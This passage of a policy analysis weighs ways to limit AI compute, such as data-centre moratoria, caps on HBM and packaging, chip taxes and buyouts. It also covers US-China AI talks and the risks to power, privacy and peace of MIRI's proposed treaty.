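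Developers can often build somewhere else. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures from the research company Cleanview:

| State | Operating capacity | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 205 MW | 9,797 MW |
| Virginia | 17,378 MW | 36,406 MW |
| Texas | 7,036 MW | 98,633 MW |

If every project planned in New York moved to Texas, Texas's total would grow by only a tenth. Many of these projects will never open anywhere, so the shift would be smaller than that. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state.

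Local pauses could slow AI more if they spread to the places where developers most want to build. But they are mainly meant to protect residents and give officials time to write permanent rules. Developers have challenged some pauses in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

### Why chips are easier to govern than gases

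Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms:

- **Detectable.** Frontier AI needs thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Owners could still hide a site, and a satellite picture doesn't show what the chips are doing.
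- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict one used for encryption.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** A few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, dominate the main steps.

The choice of measure greatly affects how much a rule covers. The Sanders bill applies to sites above 20 megawatts (Oladimeji, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A 20-megawatt site could power about 15,000 H100s, nearly a thousand times the number that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

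Sastry and colleagues apply the four tests to compute as a whole. The table extends them to materials and parts, with rough ratings. An input is "quantifiable" here if its amount indicates how much AI compute it will produce.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Rare earths | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| HBM | High | High | High | High |
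| Advanced packaging | High | High | High | Medium |
| Finished AI chips | High in large clusters, low in small ones | High | High | High |

Helium plants are easy to find, and a supplier can refuse a customer. But a supplier that delivers helium to a fab can't easily stop the fab from using it for AI chips instead of phone chips. Measuring how much helium the fab receives doesn't show which chips it makes, because the same helium could be used for either.

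Rare earths come from a more concentrated industry, and China has shown that it can cut off supply to whole countries. But the metal is very hard to trace once it is inside a motor or a machine coating, and a kilogram of dysprosium doesn't correspond to any particular number of AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much better suited to such a limit. Three companies make almost all of it, mostly for AI, and each chip needs a known amount. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million B300s.

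Packaging happens in a few large plants, where inspectors could count the wafers passing through. They would have to watch several companies, since TSMC has smaller rivals. Finished chips are the most direct measure of compute, but buyers can spread them across many small sites.

### Five ways to limit supply

The table compares five policies that a group of countries might adopt. The ratings are rough judgements, based on the assumption that some other countries do not join.

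| Policy | Falls mainly on AI? | Time until it bites | Leakage to other countries | Cost to others | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on a raw material | No | Months to years, depending on stocks | High, if outsiders can produce more | High | Easy |
| End-use licences | Yes, if buyers report honestly | Weeks to months | High, through resale | Moderate, from delays and paperwork | Easy |
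| Cap on HBM or AI packaging | Yes | About two months | Low at first, rising as outsiders build plants | Low | Fairly easy |
| Tax on AI chips | Yes | Possibly years while chips are scarce | Moderate, as data centres move | Low | Easy |
| Buyout of chips and fabs | Chips yes, fabs no | Months to years of negotiation | High if a major chipmaking country stays out | High if fabs close | Very hard for fabs |

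A raw-material quota is the least suitable limit. AI chipmakers could outbid other users for the material, and countries outside the agreement would earn high prices by supplying more of it.

End-use licences could target AI by allowing sales to hospitals and carmakers but not to AI chipmakers. But they rely on what buyers say they will do, and a government can't easily inspect factories in another country. Licences also slow legitimate trade, as China's did for gallium and germanium.

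A tax on chips would do little to reduce output while AI companies want more chips than the industry can make. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 because it is scarce. If the government takes $10,000 of that, the maker still earns $20,000 and has no reason to sell fewer. The tax would raise money immediately but would reduce output only if it wiped out the profit or discouraged companies from building new fabs. The United States already puts a 25% tariff on some of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

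Buying out chip owners is the only policy of the five that would directly shrink the installed stock. Governments could store the chips and give them back if they changed their minds. Closing fabs would be much harder to undo, because the engineers would find other jobs and their shared knowledge would be lost.

A cap on HBM has the best combination of speed and selectivity. Memory makers might resist it less than other companies would, because they could charge much more for scarce HBM and use the freed production lines for ordinary memory. Nvidia, TSMC and the AI developers would bear more of the loss.

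### Which countries would have to join?

South Korea and the United States are home to the three main HBM makers, so those two governments could start a cap on HBM. A cap on packaging would also need Taiwan. To stop outsiders from building advanced fabs, the group would also need the Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, and probably Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for those machines.

These countries now have strong reasons to refuse. South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on chip exports. Most of the countries involved have joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition that aims to keep AI supply chains running. The United States would therefore have to change its policy first, and even then it might need to offer its allies compensation.

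China matters because it has its own AI developers and chip industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

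How quickly an outsider could build powerful AI depends mainly on how many chips it already has. Take a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. Under the same assumption about H100s, the time required would be:

| H100s available | Training time |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years |

At the price MIRI uses, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments and companies could afford. A country that owned that many before the limit began could train a model of this size within a year, but a country with no chips would need far longer. ASML took decades to develop EUV machines, and China is still struggling to copy several steps in the supply chain. If governments dismantled the supply chain and retired existing chips, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade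 or more to build what it needed.

In a commentary, Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a choke point, citing widespread smuggling and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built a competitive model with limited hardware. It recommends combining limits on training with checks on who uses AI models and cloud computing.

Better algorithms are the more serious threat to a long agreement. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling to a third of the previous year's level, after three years 1,000 H100s could match a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about three months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a worldwide limit, because developers need chips to test new ones, but a limit on hardware alone would still weaken over time. MIRI proposes also banning some research, which would be much harder to verify than a cap on memory production.

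### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but no limits on chips or training.

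In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

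MIRI expects countries to reach its treaty in stages, and the incident channel resembles one of the early steps. But in MIRI's plan, both countries would also start tracking their AI hardware and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that.

Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

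Relations over chips have since worsened. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the American rule announced just before the Shenzhen meeting requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts companies based in the United States. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

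Trump's position leaves a little room for agreement. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would rule out MIRI's treaty. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. An agreement to report large training runs seems possible under that policy, but a shared cap on chips does not.

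Scher and colleagues accept that there isn't enough political will for their treaty today, but argue that this could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss. Some American politicians already want a halt. After Meta's AI chief published an essay in November warning that humans could lose control of AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development.

### Power over who gets chips

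An organisation that decided who could use AI chips would be extremely powerful. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run the treaty by unanimous agreement, at least at first, and other countries would have to accept their decisions. A government that wanted to stay in power permanently could use the same controls to deny its opponents computing power.

Chip controls can require closer monitoring of users than the uranium controls that supporters often compare them with. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without checking what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, so enforcing rules about their use means looking at what people compute. Sastry and colleagues list lost privacy and concentrated power among the dangers of chip controls. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules regularly and using controls only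 for risks that regulators have to prevent in advance.

A production cap would avoid most of the privacy problem, since inspectors would check a few factories rather than users. It could still concentrate power in large developers, which already own many chips and could outbid newcomers for the rest. Governments could auction the capped supply and limit how much any one company could buy, but they would then be deciding how much computing power each company could have.

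Krueger replies that if governments do nothing until AI causes a disaster, they may do something worse to stop AI, such as imposing mass surveillance or going to war.

### Compensation and existing chips

The largest economies could probably afford a full buyout. At $30 billion a gigawatt, rebuilding the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed in late 2025 would cost about $900 billion, or 0.8% of one year's world GDP. More data centres have been built since, and buying out the chipmakers would add a great deal to the cost.

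Governments would also have to agree on who pays. American and Chinese taxpayers might object to compensating shareholders in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Offering more than the market price for chips could increase production before the scheme began, so governments would need to exclude chips bought after a cut-off date.

A production cap would need less compensation, but it would leave existing chips in use. MIRI therefore wants governments to find those chips and bring them under inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that counting only new chips wouldn't be enough, because existing chips could train dangerous models even after they had become a small share of the total. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough either, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

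Wear and tear would reduce the number of working chips only slowly. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed or went out of use each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. They chose to leave them because existing AI models are useful, and they rely on inspections to give other countries enough warning.

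### When a limit looks like an attack

A country that loses access to a material may not believe that the purpose is to make AI safer. China issued its broad rare-earth rules in October 2025, for example, in response to new American export restrictions from the month before. CNA reports that a bill before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment could provoke China again. If the United States announced a limit on HBM that applied only to foreign buyers, China would reasonably see it as part of the same rivalry.

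The best way to reduce this danger is to apply the limit at home as well. A cap on total HBM production would constrain American AI companies more than Chinese ones, because the American companies buy most of it. Governments could also announce the cap well in advance, publish the conditions for ending it and let rivals inspect the factories. China might still object that a worldwide cap would preserve America's lead in installed chips. The United States could respond by offering to put some of its existing chips under inspection too.

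MIRI's treaty carries a greater risk of conflict because it would allow members to use force. They could impose sanctions on a country that was trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, take limited military action. Members would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimise harm to others and stop once the project stopped. MIRI argues that countries frightened of superintelligence might attack each other even without a treaty, and that clear rules and inspections would make this less likely.

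That argument is more convincing for small countries than for the United States or China. A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to help the others ensure that it couldn't build superintelligence afterwards. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give up the ability to build it as it leaves, and the other could force it to do so only by risking a war between nuclear powers.
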